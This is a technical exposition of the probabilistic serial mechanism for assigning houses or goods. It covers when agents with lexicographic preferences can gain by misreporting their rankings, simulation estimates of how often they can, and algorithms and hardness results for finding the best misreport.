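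The proof also applies to some agents who receive more than the smallest supply. The condition serves only to guarantee that somebody else eats the sacrificed good. If agent 1 would truthfully receive only part of B, and B runs out, then somebody else eats the rest, however large r_1 is. A lie can therefore benefit a lexicographic agent only if the first good it postpones is one that the agent would have received whole by telling the truth. An agent whose truthful allocation contains no whole good cannot gain by lying.

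This test is easy to apply because it takes only one run of the procedure with the truthful ranking. Passing it is sufficient for truth-telling to be a best response to the other agents' reports, but not necessary, since an agent may receive a whole good and still have no profitable lie.

### What the theorem implies for houses

With one copy of each house, every q_j is 1, so the condition depends only on whether an agent's shares can sum to more than 1.

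| Case | Total per agent, r_i | Supply of each house, q_j | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more houses than agents (m ≤ n) | m/n | 1 | Yes |
| More houses than agents, one-house version | 1 | 1 | Yes, with equality when r_i = q_j |
| More houses than agents, all-houses version | m/n | 1 | No, because m/n is above 1 |

When there are fewer houses than agents, reducing each agent's total from 1 to m/n makes supply equal demand. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) instead adds dummy items, worth nothing to anyone, until there are as many items as agents. If everyone ranks the dummies last, the agents eat the real houses until time m/n and the dummies after that. Both methods give the agents the same shares of the real houses, and either one allows the theorem to be applied.

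When there are more houses than agents, Garg and colleagues use the one-house version. The theorem covers this version because it requires only that supply be at least as large as demand. Some houses may have uneaten shares at the end, but the proof already covers this case. If the sacrificed house lasts until time 1, a truthful agent would spend all its remaining time eating that house, so starting later can only give the agent less of it.

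Lexicographic strategyproofness implies both the weak and the convex versions, so PS has these properties too when there are surplus houses and nobody can receive more than one. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, reach the same result another way. In their model, every agent receives exactly one object and there are at least as many units as agents, which allows for surplus objects. They study mechanisms, including PS, under which truth-telling is optimal for agents whose utilities fall steeply enough from one object to the next, and they show that lexicographic strategyproofness is the limiting case of this property.

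The theorem also applies when houses or schools have several identical places. A pupil needs one seat and every school has at least one, so the smallest q_j is at least 1 and every r_i is at most 1. In *A note on object allocation under lexicographic preferences*, Saban and Sethuraman (2014) state the result in this form for agents who each receive one unit in total. The condition can then fail only if some good is available in a quantity below 1, such as a flat that is free for only half the year when each tenant is to receive a full year of housing. For such cases, Saban and Sethuraman work out when any efficient and envy-free rule could make truth-telling optimal.

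### What "PS is manipulable when m > n" means

Statements that lexicographic agents can manipulate PS when there are more houses than agents refer to the all-houses version. Hosseini and colleagues write in their abstract that PS is strategyproof under lexicographic preferences when there are no more houses than agents, but "strictly manipulable" when there are more. They explain that an agent's eating capacity is then greater than 1. Aziz and colleagues, who also use the all-houses version, write that truth-telling need not be a lexicographic best response when m > n.

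Hosseini and colleagues use an example with two agents and four houses. Agent 1 ranks the houses h1, h2, h3, h4 and agent 2 ranks them h2, h3, h1, h4. In the all-houses version, where each agent receives two houses in total, agent 1 gains by reporting h2, h1, h3, h4. If the eating stops at time 1 and agent 1 is truthful, it eats h1 alone until then and receives it with certainty. If it lies, the two agents share h2 until time 1/2, after which agent 1 eats half of h1 and agent 2 eats half of h3. Agent 1 then receives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which is worse than receiving h1 with certainty under any utilities that agree with its ranking.

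The stopping time matters because it determines how much of a house an agent loses by postponing it. In the one-house version, agent 1 needs all its eating time to finish h1, so any time it spends elsewhere reduces its share of h1. In the all-houses version, it has two units of time, and h1 takes only one. Agent 2 has other houses to eat and comes to h1 late, if at all, so agent 1 can compete for h2 first and still eat all of h1, its favourite.

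Hosseini and colleagues explain the failure differently. They derive lexicographic strategyproofness from bounded invariance, under which an agent cannot increase its share of a house by reordering the houses it ranks below that one, and they state that PS loses this property when m > n. But the eating procedure has the property for any number of houses. If two reports agree from the top of the ranking down to some house, the two runs are identical until that house runs out or the meal ends, so the agent's share of it is the same. The all-houses version can instead lack a competitor for the postponed house. In the example, agent 1 moves h2 above its favourite, h1, rather than only reordering the houses below h1.

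If a university gives each student a single room, students with lexicographic preferences therefore can't gain by lying about their rankings, even when there are far more rooms than students. This guarantee doesn't extend to two heirs who divide an entire estate of three or more objects, so one of them may gain by lying.

### Unequal speeds

The theorem lets agents eat at different speeds, as long as each agent's speed r_i is constant. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also considered speeds that change over time and differ between agents. Such speeds can produce every ordinally efficient assignment, including ones that treat agents unequally. Schulman and Vazirani prove a similar result for their model and show that the rule is always efficient when extended to such speeds. However, the extended rule may no longer guarantee that agents can't gain by lying.

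Their counterexample has four agents and four houses, with every r_i and q_j equal to 1:

- agents 1 and 2 rank h1, h2, h3, h4
- agents 3 and 4 rank h2, h4, h3, h1

Agent 1 eats at speed 1 throughout. Agents 2, 3 and 4 eat at speed 1 until time 1/2, pause until time 5/6, and then eat at speed 3 until time 1. Each agent still eats one unit in total.

If everyone is truthful, agents 1 and 2 finish h1 at time 1/2, and agents 3 and 4 finish h2 at the same time. Agent 1 then eats h3 alone during the pause. In the last sixth of a unit of time, agents 1 and 2 both eat h3 while agents 3 and 4 eat h4. Agent 1 receives (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0).

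Suppose that agent 1 reports h2, h1, h3, h4. It shares h2 with agents 3 and 4 until that house runs out at time 1/3, and then joins agent 2 at h1. At time 1/2, a third of h1 is left and agent 2 pauses, so agent 1 eats the rest alone, finishing at time 5/6. Agent 1 ends with (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0). By lying, it gets as much of h1 as it would by telling the truth, and a third of h2 in place of a third of h3.

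Under equal speeds the same lie fails:

| Speeds | Agent 1's lottery from the truth | Agent 1's lottery from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| All agents eat at speed 1 throughout | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Agents 2, 3 and 4 pause from 1/2 to 5/6 | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0) |

The pause does not affect agent 1's lottery under a truthful report, but it removes the loss agent 1 would otherwise suffer by lying. The lottery from lying stochastically dominates the truthful one, so the rule with these speeds is not even weakly strategyproof.

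In this example, the proof fails at its end, where it relies on the other eaters of the sacrificed good continuing to eat it. By time 1/2, agent 2 has eaten half of h1, as in the truthful run, but it then stops and leaves the rest to agent 1. Schulman and Vazirani write that the proof breaks down where it first uses the times at which goods run out, in the step about goods that run out before B. That step does not fail here, because no house runs out before h1 in the truthful run.

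The example works only if agent 2 pauses completely. If agent 2 merely slowed to a tenth of its normal speed, it would take a little of the remaining third of h1, and agent 1's share would be about 0.47 instead of 1/2. A lexicographic agent would then prefer to tell the truth. The proof works even if speeds vary over time and between agents, provided that they are set in advance and never fall to zero. Changing everyone's speed in the same way is also harmless, as Schulman and Vazirani note, because it only changes how fast the clock runs.

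Pauses are still a natural part of the extended rule. Schulman and Vazirani use them to show that suitable speeds can produce any efficient assignment, letting one agent eat at a time while the others wait.

Cho considers a variant in which the eating speed depends on the house and the time but is the same for all agents. For example, a university could favour students who prefer double rooms by letting everyone eat double rooms faster. Agents with the same ranking would still receive the same lottery. Cho finds that this rule is still ordinally efficient but is no longer lexicographically strategyproof if the speeds differ too much across houses.

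### Other ways to lose the competitor

Competition for a postponed good can also disappear when all agents eat at the same speed. Schulman and Vazirani describe a rule that, when an agent finishes one good, reserves for it a share of the next good on its list that is not yet fully reserved. The agent then receives that share at speed 1. The rule is efficient and envy-free, but a lexicographic agent can gain by lying.

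In their example with eight agents and eight goods, named A to H, agent 1 ranks the goods alphabetically. If it tells the truth, it receives a quarter each of A, C, D and F. Agent 8 will take only the three quarters of D it has reserved, and nobody else wants the last quarter soon. Agent 1 can therefore misreport its ranking to take a quarter of E before E is fully reserved, then return for the last quarter of D. It ends with a quarter each of A, C, D and E, which is better for it because it prefers E to F. Under PS, agent 8 would keep eating D until it ran out, and the same lie would cut agent 1's share of D from 3/8 to 1/4.

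Preferences for combinations of goods can have a similar effect. Schulman and Vazirani extend their model to agents who want goods in fixed proportions, known as Leontief bundles. In one example, four agents share one unit of A, one of B and two of C, and each receives one unit in total. Agent 1 wants single goods and ranks them A, B, C. Agents 2 and 3 most want A and B together in equal amounts, and then C. Agent 4 wants B first and then C. If agent 1 tells the truth, it receives (1/2, 0, 1/2). If it starts with B instead, B runs out at time 1/3. Agents 2 and 3 can then no longer get their bundle, so they move to C. Agent 1 takes the rest of A and ends with (2/3, 1/3, 0). It gets more of A by lying, even though every r_i is 1 and no supply is below 1.

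The proof starts from the claim that an agent loses nothing by asking for a good that has already run out. This claim fails for a rule that works in rounds. In round i, agents who are not yet full ask for the i-th good on their list, and those who ask for the same good divide what is left of it equally, up to one unit in total per agent. Schulman and Vazirani's example has four agents and four goods. Agent 1 ranks A, B, C, D, agents 2 and 3 rank A, C, B, D, and agent 4 ranks B first. In the first round, the first three agents each get a third of A, and agent 4 takes all of B. If agent 1 is truthful, it wastes the second round asking for B, while agents 2 and 3 divide C between them. Agent 1 ends with a third of A and two thirds of D. By reporting A, C, B, D, it would get a third each of A, C and D. PS has no rounds, so agent 1 could start eating B as soon as A ran out, when agent 4 would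 have eaten only a third of B.

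## More houses than agents: when misreporting pays

When there are more houses than agents and the eating continues until every house is gone, even a lexicographic agent can gain by lying. For example, suppose there are two agents and three houses, and agent 1 ranks the houses A, B, C while agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. They eat for 3/2 units of time, so each agent receives one and a half houses on average.

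### The smallest case

If both agents are truthful, agent 1 eats A alone and agent 2 eats B alone until time 1, and then they share C. If agent 1 reports B, A, C instead, both agents start on B and finish it at time 1/2. Agent 1 then eats A alone while agent 2 eats C alone, and both finish at time 3/2.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 1's shares of A, B, C | Agent 2's shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
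| A, B, C (true) | (1, 0, 1/2) | (0, 1, 1/2) |
| B, A, C | (1, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1) |

Schulman and Vazirani use this example to show that their theorem can fail without its condition on supplies and totals. A lexicographic agent prefers the lottery from lying because it gives the same share of A and more of B. That lottery also stochastically dominates the truthful one, since agent 1's running totals rise from 1, 1, 3/2 to 1, 3/2, 3/2. Agent 1 therefore gains under any utilities that agree with its ranking.

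In the final draw, agent 1 receives A for certain whether it tells the truth or lies. If it tells the truth, agent 2 receives B for certain and a coin toss decides who gets C. If it lies, agent 2 receives C for certain and the coin toss decides who gets B.

The lie works because agent 2 ranks A last and has two other houses to eat first, so A will still be whole if agent 1 comes to it half a unit of time late. But agent 2 starts on B at once and will have finished it by the time a truthful agent 1 is free. Agent 1 therefore gains by eating its share of B first and A afterwards. No other report improves on this. Reporting A, C, B gives the same lottery as the truth, and each of the remaining three reports leaves agent 1 with only half of A.

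The lie harms only agent 2, which loses half of B and gets half of C instead. The resulting assignment is still ordinally efficient and envy-free under the true rankings. In the earlier example with three agents and three houses, by contrast, the lie left two agents with shares they both would have liked to trade.

Agent 2 can protect itself by reporting B, A, C, which moves A up from last place to second. If agent 1 is truthful, this changes nothing, because A is gone by the time agent 2 finishes B. But if agent 1 starts with B, both agents move to A once B is gone, and agent 1 gets only half of its favourite house. *Strategic aspects of the probabilistic serial rule for the allocation of goods* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) proves that two agents always have a pair of reports that gives the same assignment as truth-telling and that neither can gain by changing its own report. Finding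 such reports requires knowing both true rankings.

### Weak strategyproofness fails too

Kojima had already found that PS is not weakly strategyproof once agents can receive more than one house, and that neither is any other efficient and envy-free rule. According to Aziz and colleagues, two examples in Kojima's paper show an agent lying to get a lottery that stochastically dominates the one from telling the truth. Hosseini and colleagues add that this can happen with only two agents.

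Their example is the one described earlier, with two agents and four houses. The lie changes agent 1's lottery from (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1/2, 0, 1/2), even though agent 2 ranks agent 1's favourite third rather than last.

With more houses, an agent can postpone several safe houses in turn. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, two agents divide six houses. Agent 1 ranks them h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, and agent 2 ranks them h3, h6, h4, h5, h1, h2. Agent 2 ranks agent 1's two favourites last.

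| Agent 1's report | Agent 1's shares of h1 to h6 |
|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6 (true) | (1, 1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| h3, h1, h2, h4, h5, h6 | (1, 1, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) |
| h3, h1, h4, h2, h5, h6 | (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) |

With the second report, agent 1 takes half of h3 before the two safe houses, h1 and h2. With the third, it also takes a share of h4 between h1 and h2. Agent 1 receives all of h1 and h2 in every case, and each lottery in the table dominates the one above it.

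### The exact boundary

The smallest case extends to any n ≥ 2 agents and any m > n houses. Suppose agent 1 ranks A first and B second, while every other agent ranks B first and A last.

**If agent 1 is truthful**, it eats A alone and finishes at time 1. The other n − 1 agents cannot reach A before then, because they eat the other m − 1 houses first, which takes (m − 1)/(n − 1) > 1 units of time. They finish B at time 1/(n − 1), which is no later than time 1, so agent 1 gets all of A and none of B.

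**If agent 1 puts B ahead of A**, all n agents eat B together until time 1/n, and agent 1 gets 1/n of it. Agent 1 then needs one more unit of time for A, until time 1 + 1/n. Two things could prevent it from finishing:

- The meal could end too early. It ends at time m/n, which is at least 1 + 1/n exactly when m is at least n + 1.
- The other agents could arrive at A. They first have to eat the m − 2 houses other than A and B, which takes (m − 2)/(n − 1) units of time. This is at least 1 exactly when m is at least n + 1.

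Both conditions hold whenever m > n, so agent 1 gets all of A and 1/n of B. A lexicographic agent prefers this to all of A and none of B. Schulman and Vazirani proved that PS is lexicographically strategyproof when m ≤ n, so for the all-houses version, PS is lexicographically strategyproof if and only if m ≤ n.

The same lie fails with one fewer house. If m = n, the other agents finish the remaining houses before agent 1 finishes A, and then they eat some of A. Agent 1 ends with 1/n of B but only 1 − 1/n of A. With three agents and three houses, for example, it would give up a guaranteed A for the lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0).

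Weak strategyproofness has the same boundary. Suppose the other agents also rank the remaining houses in the same order as agent 1. If agent 1 reports truthfully, it receives A and a 1/n share of each house it ranks from n + 1 to m. The lie replaces its share of the house ranked n + 1 with an equal share of B and leaves its other shares unchanged. With five agents and seven houses, agent 1 would exchange a fifth of its sixth choice for a fifth of its second choice. The lottery from lying stochastically dominates the truthful one for every m > n.

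Still, under some sets of rankings, no agent can gain by lying. This is true for any m when all agents have the same ranking, for example.

### The threshold for unequal amounts

For divisible goods, the theorem of Schulman and Vazirani covers cases where the largest total, r_1, is no more than the smallest supply, q_1. In the smallest case above, r_1 is one and a half times q_1, which leaves open what happens in between. They credit Jeremy Hurwitz with the observation that similar examples exist whenever

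r_1 ≥ q_1 / (1 − q_2/Σq),

where q_2 is the second-smallest supply and Σq is the total supply of all goods.

The formula follows from the same lie. Eating lasts one unit of time in this model, and if supply equals demand, the agents together eat Σq in that time. If everyone starts on the second-smallest good, it runs out at time q_2/Σq. Agent 1 can then eat r_1(1 − q_2/Σq) in the remaining time. It loses nothing by lying if this amount is at least q_1, the size of the smallest good, and rearranging that condition gives Hurwitz's threshold.

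Schulman and Vazirani write only that the bound appears to be tight, but the proof of their theorem can confirm it. A lie can help a lexicographic agent only if the agent still gets all of the first good it postpones. Before starting on that good, the agent must keep taking another good until that other good runs out. If the postponed good is the smallest one, the wait lasts at least q_2/Σq, so the agent needs a total of at least Hurwitz's threshold to finish the postponed good in the remaining time. Postponing any other good requires a total at least as large.

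For the three laboratories that share three 10-hour machines, the threshold is 10/(1 − 10/30) = 15 hours. The laboratory entitled to 12 hours, whose case the theorem did not settle, is below this threshold, so it cannot gain by misreporting its ranking either.

For houses there is no such gap. Every supply is 1, the total supply is m and each agent's total is m/n, so the condition becomes m/n ≥ m/(m − 1). This holds exactly when n ≤ m − 1, that is, when m > n. With one more house than agents, the two sides are equal, and agent 1 finishes its favourite house just as the meal ends.

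### How often a profitable lie exists

The boundary shows whether a profitable lie can exist, but not how common such lies are. *Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms Under Various Preferences* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2017) estimates this using 1,000 random profiles for each combination of agents and houses. A profile consists of one ranking per agent, and every ranking was equally likely. For each profile, the researchers checked whether at least one agent could gain by lying while the others reported truthfully. The paper lists the results for 2 to 10 agents and 2 to 10 houses, using the all-houses version of PS.

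The first table gives the percentage of profiles in which some agent's truthful lottery does not dominate every lottery the agent could get by misreporting. Such an agent would gain by misreporting under some utilities that agree with its ranking.

| Agents | 2 houses | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 31 | 53 | 78 | 87 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 0 | 24 | 77 | 96 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
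| 4 | 0 | 42 | 72 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 66 | 94 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 59 | 90 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 76 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 79 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With two houses, no agent can gain by misreporting, because no lie raises their share of their best house and their total share is fixed. With more than five agents and more than five houses, at least one agent has a possible gain from misreporting in nearly every profile, whether or not houses outnumber agents.

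When m ≤ n, the simulation found no profile in which a lexicographic agent could gain by lying and none in which a lie led to a dominating lottery, as the theorem requires. The next table covers m > n, where both occur. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of profiles in which a lexicographic agent could gain, and the second is the percentage in which some lie gives a dominating lottery.

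| Agents | 3 houses | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 / 31 | 53 / 53 | 78 / 78 | 87 / 87 | 95 / 95 | 97 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| 3 | – | 5 / 5 | 27 / 26 | 54 / 53 | 69 / 68 | 83 / 80 | 92 / 90 | 94 / 94 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 / 1 | 18 / 17 | 35 / 33 | 54 / 52 | 69 / 65 | 85 / 79 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 18 / 18 | 36 / 32 | 55 / 49 |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 8 | 25 / 23 |
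| 7 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 / 0 |

The two figures never differ by more than 6 percentage points. So in most profiles where a lexicographic agent can gain by misreporting, some agent has a misreport that would benefit it under any utilities consistent with its ranking.

When houses barely outnumber agents, profitable lies of this kind are rare unless there are very few agents. The general construction provides one at every size, so they exist even for five agents and six houses, or for eight and nine, even though the results for those sizes are zero. Such a lie requires an agent who would receive a whole house by reporting truthfully, so everyone else must leave that house alone while the agent eats it. With many agents and hardly any spare houses, another agent usually eats part of it.

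Hosseini and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the share of these profiles approaches 1 as m − n grows. Their figures suggest that the ratio m/n predicts the share better than m − n does. With three more houses than agents, the lexicographic share falls from 78% for two agents to 6% for seven. With twice as many houses as agents, it stays between 53% and 55% for two to five agents.

### Particular utilities and the size of the gain

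The first table includes a profile if at least one agent could gain by misreporting under some suitable utilities, even if those utilities are unlikely. The journal version of the study, which Hosseini, Larson and Cohen published in 2018 under the same title, also gives results for linear utilities, where utility falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking and the last house is worth 0.

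With four agents and four houses, the share of manipulable profiles falls from 72% under the generous count to 11% under linear utilities. With eight of each, it falls from 99% to 60%. The drop is smaller when houses outnumber agents. With four agents and eight houses, the share under linear utilities is still 85%.

Under linear utilities, the gain from lying averages 1% or less of the truthful expected utility when there are as many houses as agents, and up to 12% when two agents divide many houses. These averages appear to include profiles where nobody can gain. With two agents and three houses, every manipulable profile is the A, B, C example with the names changed. In that example, lying raises agent 1's expected utility from 2 to 2.5, a gain of 25%. A third of all profiles are manipulable, so the average gain over all profiles is about 8%, which matches the figure the study reports.

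Hosseini and colleagues also use a parameter α to vary how steeply utilities fall. Positive values describe risk-averse agents, who value their top houses almost equally, and negative values describe risk-seeking agents, who care mostly about the first. With three houses, the second is worth 1/(1 + e^(−α)) times as much as the first, which is 12% at α = −2, 50% at α = 0 and 88% at α = 2. In the earlier example with three agents and three houses, agent 1 gains by lying if its second choice is worth more than 3/4 of its first, which under these utilities means α above about 1.1.

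In the simulations, the share of manipulable profiles rises as agents become more risk-averse and falls as they become more risk-seeking. When m ≤ n, the share goes to zero as agents become more risk-seeking, as one would expect, since they increasingly resemble lexicographic agents. When m > n, the share approaches 1 as m/n grows, even for risk-seeking agents.

### How far to trust the percentages

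The three versions of the study describe its method differently. The 2015 paper reports sampling 1,000 random profiles per size. The 2017 version reports enumerating every profile except with ten agents and nine or ten houses, and the journal version reports enumerating all of them. Neither claim of enumeration can be right for the larger sizes, because eight agents and eight houses allow about 7 × 10³⁶ profiles.

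The figures for small sizes also seem to come from samples of profiles. With two agents and three houses, exactly a third of the profiles are manipulable, but the table lists 31%. With two agents and four houses, the journal version gives 53% for all possible utilities but 56% for linear ones, which would be impossible if both figures covered every profile. If each figure comes from 1,000 profiles, it may be off by about 3 percentage points.

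A more serious limitation is the assumption that every ranking is equally likely and that agents' rankings are independent. People often agree about which flats or heirlooms are best, and agreement removes opportunities to lie, because an agent can never safely postpone a house that everybody wants. The later versions test this assumption with two other models. In the Mallows model, rankings cluster around one or more reference rankings, and in the urn model, each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. Hosseini and colleagues find the same patterns in both, but manipulability grows somewhat more slowly as houses become more plentiful.

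Aziz and colleagues ran a separate simulation with 1,000 profiles for each size up to eight agents and eight houses. They counted a profile as manipulable if at least one agent could raise its expected utility by misreporting. They compared uniformly random rankings with single-peaked ones and tried several kinds of utilities. Random utilities with uniformly random rankings produced the largest share of manipulable profiles at every size but one. The share grew with the number of houses per agent and peaked at around 99%. Single-peaked rankings almost always lowered it.

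Aziz and colleagues report finding no manipulable profiles when each house was worth about twice as much as the next and there were no more agents than houses. They must mean at least as many agents as houses. With two agents and three houses, a third of all profiles let some agent gain by misreporting under any utilities, so a sample of 1,000 profiles would almost certainly have included some.

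## Finding the best report when truth-telling is not optimal

An agent ranking m houses has m! possible reports. If it knows the others' reports, it can run the eating procedure for each of its own and choose the one with the best result. This takes 720 runs with six houses but quickly becomes impractical as the number of houses grows. Aziz and colleagues found a much faster method for lexicographic agents. These agents need it only in the all-houses version with more houses than agents, because otherwise truth-telling is already their best response.

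### Building the list one house at a time

The algorithm takes the houses h1 to hm in agent 1's true order of preference and builds a list of houses for agent 1 to eat. After step i, the list is the best possible for an agent who cares only about its i best houses and stops eating at the end of the list. The next step inserts the next house where agent 1 gets as much of it as possible while keeping the same shares of the first i houses.

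The method relies on the lemma that a lexicographic best response over all the houses gives the agent the same shares of its i best houses as a best response over those i houses alone. A lexicographic agent gives up none of a better house for any amount of a worse one. Roughly speaking, eating a worse house early also does not help the agent get more of the better ones, because it takes time and makes the worse house run out sooner, so the other agents eating that house move on to other houses sooner.

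As before, if agent 1 postponed a house that it receives only partly, it would get less of that house, and the new house, which it likes less, could not make up for the loss. The list therefore stays fixed up to and including the last house that agent 1 receives only partly.

Agent 1 receives every house after that point whole. It can delay eating these houses, provided it finishes each one before any other agent would start on it. Aziz and colleagues define a house's eating start time as the time when an agent first eats from it. For a house that agent 1 wants whole, the time when another agent would start eating acts as a deadline. Each of these houses takes one unit of time to eat, and when jobs take equally long, doing them in order of deadline meets all fixed deadlines if any order does.

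The algorithm therefore sorts the waiting houses by eating start time, earliest first, and breaks ties by agent 1's true ranking. Aziz and colleagues call this the stingy ordering. To find the start times for a position, the algorithm runs the eating procedure with a report that contains only the houses before that position. It repeats this for each position because the start times can change. An agent who finds a house gone moves on to its next one earlier.

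To add a new house, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Keep the list up to the last house that agent 1 receives partly. If there is none, the whole list is open to change.
2. Put the new house in the first open position and arrange the waiting houses behind it in the stingy ordering.
3. Run the eating procedure. If agent 1's share of any better house has changed, move the new house one position later and try again.
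4. Otherwise, look at agent 1's share of the new house. If it is zero, leave the house out. If it is a part, keep this position, because a later one would give less. If it is the whole house, move it later if another waiting house is more urgent and the shares allow it.

Aziz and colleagues give a total running time on the order of nm³ steps. Their printed pseudocode needs two corrections. The main loop runs over houses, so its limit should be m instead of n. The last tests should check the share of the new house, h_i, instead of h_1.

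### The six-house case

In the earlier example with two agents and six houses, agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6 and agent 2 ranks h3, h6, h4, h5, h1, h2. Truth-telling gives agent 1 all of h1 and h2 and half of h4 and h5. The main steps of the algorithm are:

| New house | List tried | Agent 1's shares of h1 to h6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | h1, h2 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Keep |
| h3 | h3, h1, h2 | (1, 1, 1/2, 0, 0, 0) | Keep |
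| h4 | h3, h4, h1, h2 | (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 0, 0) | Too early: costs half of h2 |
| h4 | h3, h1, h4, h2 | (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | Keep |
| h5 | h3, h1, h4, h5, h2 | (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | Too early: costs half of h2 |
| h5 | h3, h1, h4, h2, h5 | (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | Leave out: h5 is gone |
| h6 | h3, h1, h4, h6, h2 | (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | Leave out: h6 is gone |

Once h3 is on the list, it must stay first, because agent 2 eats the other half. Agent 1 should then eat h1 before h4, even though agent 2 would start h4 at time 3/2, long before it wanted h1 or h2. Eating h1 first leaves half of h4 for agent 2, which keeps agent 2 away from h2 until the procedure ends at time 3. If agent 1 instead ate all of h4 right after h3, agent 2 would run out of other houses at time 5/2 and join agent 1 at h2.

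The final list is h3, h1, h4, h2, and agent 1 can add h5 and h6 at the end. Compared with telling the truth, agent 1 gains half of h3 and loses half of h5.

The order of the safe houses can matter as well. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents and ten houses:

- agent 1 ranks the houses h1 to h10 in order
- agent 2 ranks h8, h3, h5, h2, h10, h1, h6, h7, h4, h9
- agent 3 ranks h9, h4, h7, h1, h2, h6, h5, h3, h8, h10

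The algorithm returns the report h3, h2, h1, h6, which lists agent 1's three favourites in reverse order. Agent 2 would start on h3 at time 1 and on h2 at time 2, and nobody else would want h1 before time 3. Agent 1 finishes each of the three just in time to get all of it, and also gets a third of h6. If it swapped h2 and h1, it would start on h2 when agent 2 does and get only half of it. If agent 1 reports truthfully, it gets all of h1 and h2, none of h3, 1/2 of h5, 3/4 of h6 and 1/12 of h10.

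### Expected utility with two agents

When there are only two agents, an agent's utilities affect its best report only through its ranking of the houses. The two agents always finish eating their current houses at the same time. They take half a unit of time if they share a house and a full unit if they eat different ones, so every share is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Aziz and colleagues use this to turn PS into a picking game. They cut each house in half and let the agents take turns picking halves, starting with agent 1. Each agent ends up with the same amount of every house as under PS. Kohler and Chandrasekaran had shown in 1971 how to find the best response in such a game quickly.

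The method goes through the objects in agent 1's true order and adds each one to a target set if agent 1 can still obtain the whole set. To test a target set, agent 1 picks its objects in agent 2's order of preference, starting with those agent 2 would take soonest. This one test is enough, because if that order fails, every other order fails too.

This gives the lexicographically best set, which is also best for any expected-utility agent, by an exchange argument. Suppose that agent 1 can obtain some other set. Bouveret and Lang proved that it can then also obtain that set with one object replaced by a better one from the lexicographically best set. Each replacement raises the agent's utility, and repeating it leads to the lexicographically best set. The report h3, h1, h4, h2, h5, h6 is therefore optimal in the six-house case under any utilities that agree with agent 1's ranking.

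### Why the general case is hard

With three or more agents, the lexicographic best response may not maximise expected utility, as the lie in the three-agent example shows. Aziz and colleagues prove that maximising expected utility is NP-hard when the numbers of agents and houses can grow. A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for every problem in the class NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which none is known. Even deciding whether any lie gives higher expected utility than the truth is NP-hard.

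Their proof turns a version of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into an assignment problem. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each contain three conditions, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". A solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause.

In the assignment problem, agent 1 goes through one round per variable. Each round offers it two houses that it values almost equally, one for "true" and one for "false", and a different pair of other agents eats each house. The house that agent 1 eats first represents the variable's value. Agent 1 and the first pair finish that house in 1/3 of a unit of time. By then the second pair has eaten two thirds of the other house, and agent 1 helps them finish it in another 1/9. The first pair is now 1/9 of a unit ahead of the second and stays ahead by that amount. In every round except the final one,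 agent 1 spends the last 1/18 of a unit on a house that it shares with 17 agents from copies of the construction, which keeps the rounds synchronized.

After the last round, agent 1 starts eating a prize house. For each clause, three other agents must finish three houses together before joining agent 1 there. These agents belong to the opposites of the clause's three conditions, so all three have a lead if agent 1's choices violate all three conditions. They then reach the prize house after 24/27 of a unit, but they need at least 25/27 if at least one of them has no lead. The proof sets the target utility so that agent 1 reaches it only if it can eat 25/27 of the prize house, which requires its choices to satisfy every clause.

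The difficulty comes from near-ties in agent 1's preferences. In each round, agent 1 hardly cares which of the two houses it eats first, but the combination of its choices determines how much of the prize house it gets. A lexicographic agent would always start with the house it likes slightly better, so it would have no combinations to search.

NP-hardness describes the worst case for large problems, so it gives little protection against manipulation when there are six houses and a computer can try all 720 reports. An agent who is satisfied with any gain can also test a few simple swaps without looking for the best report.

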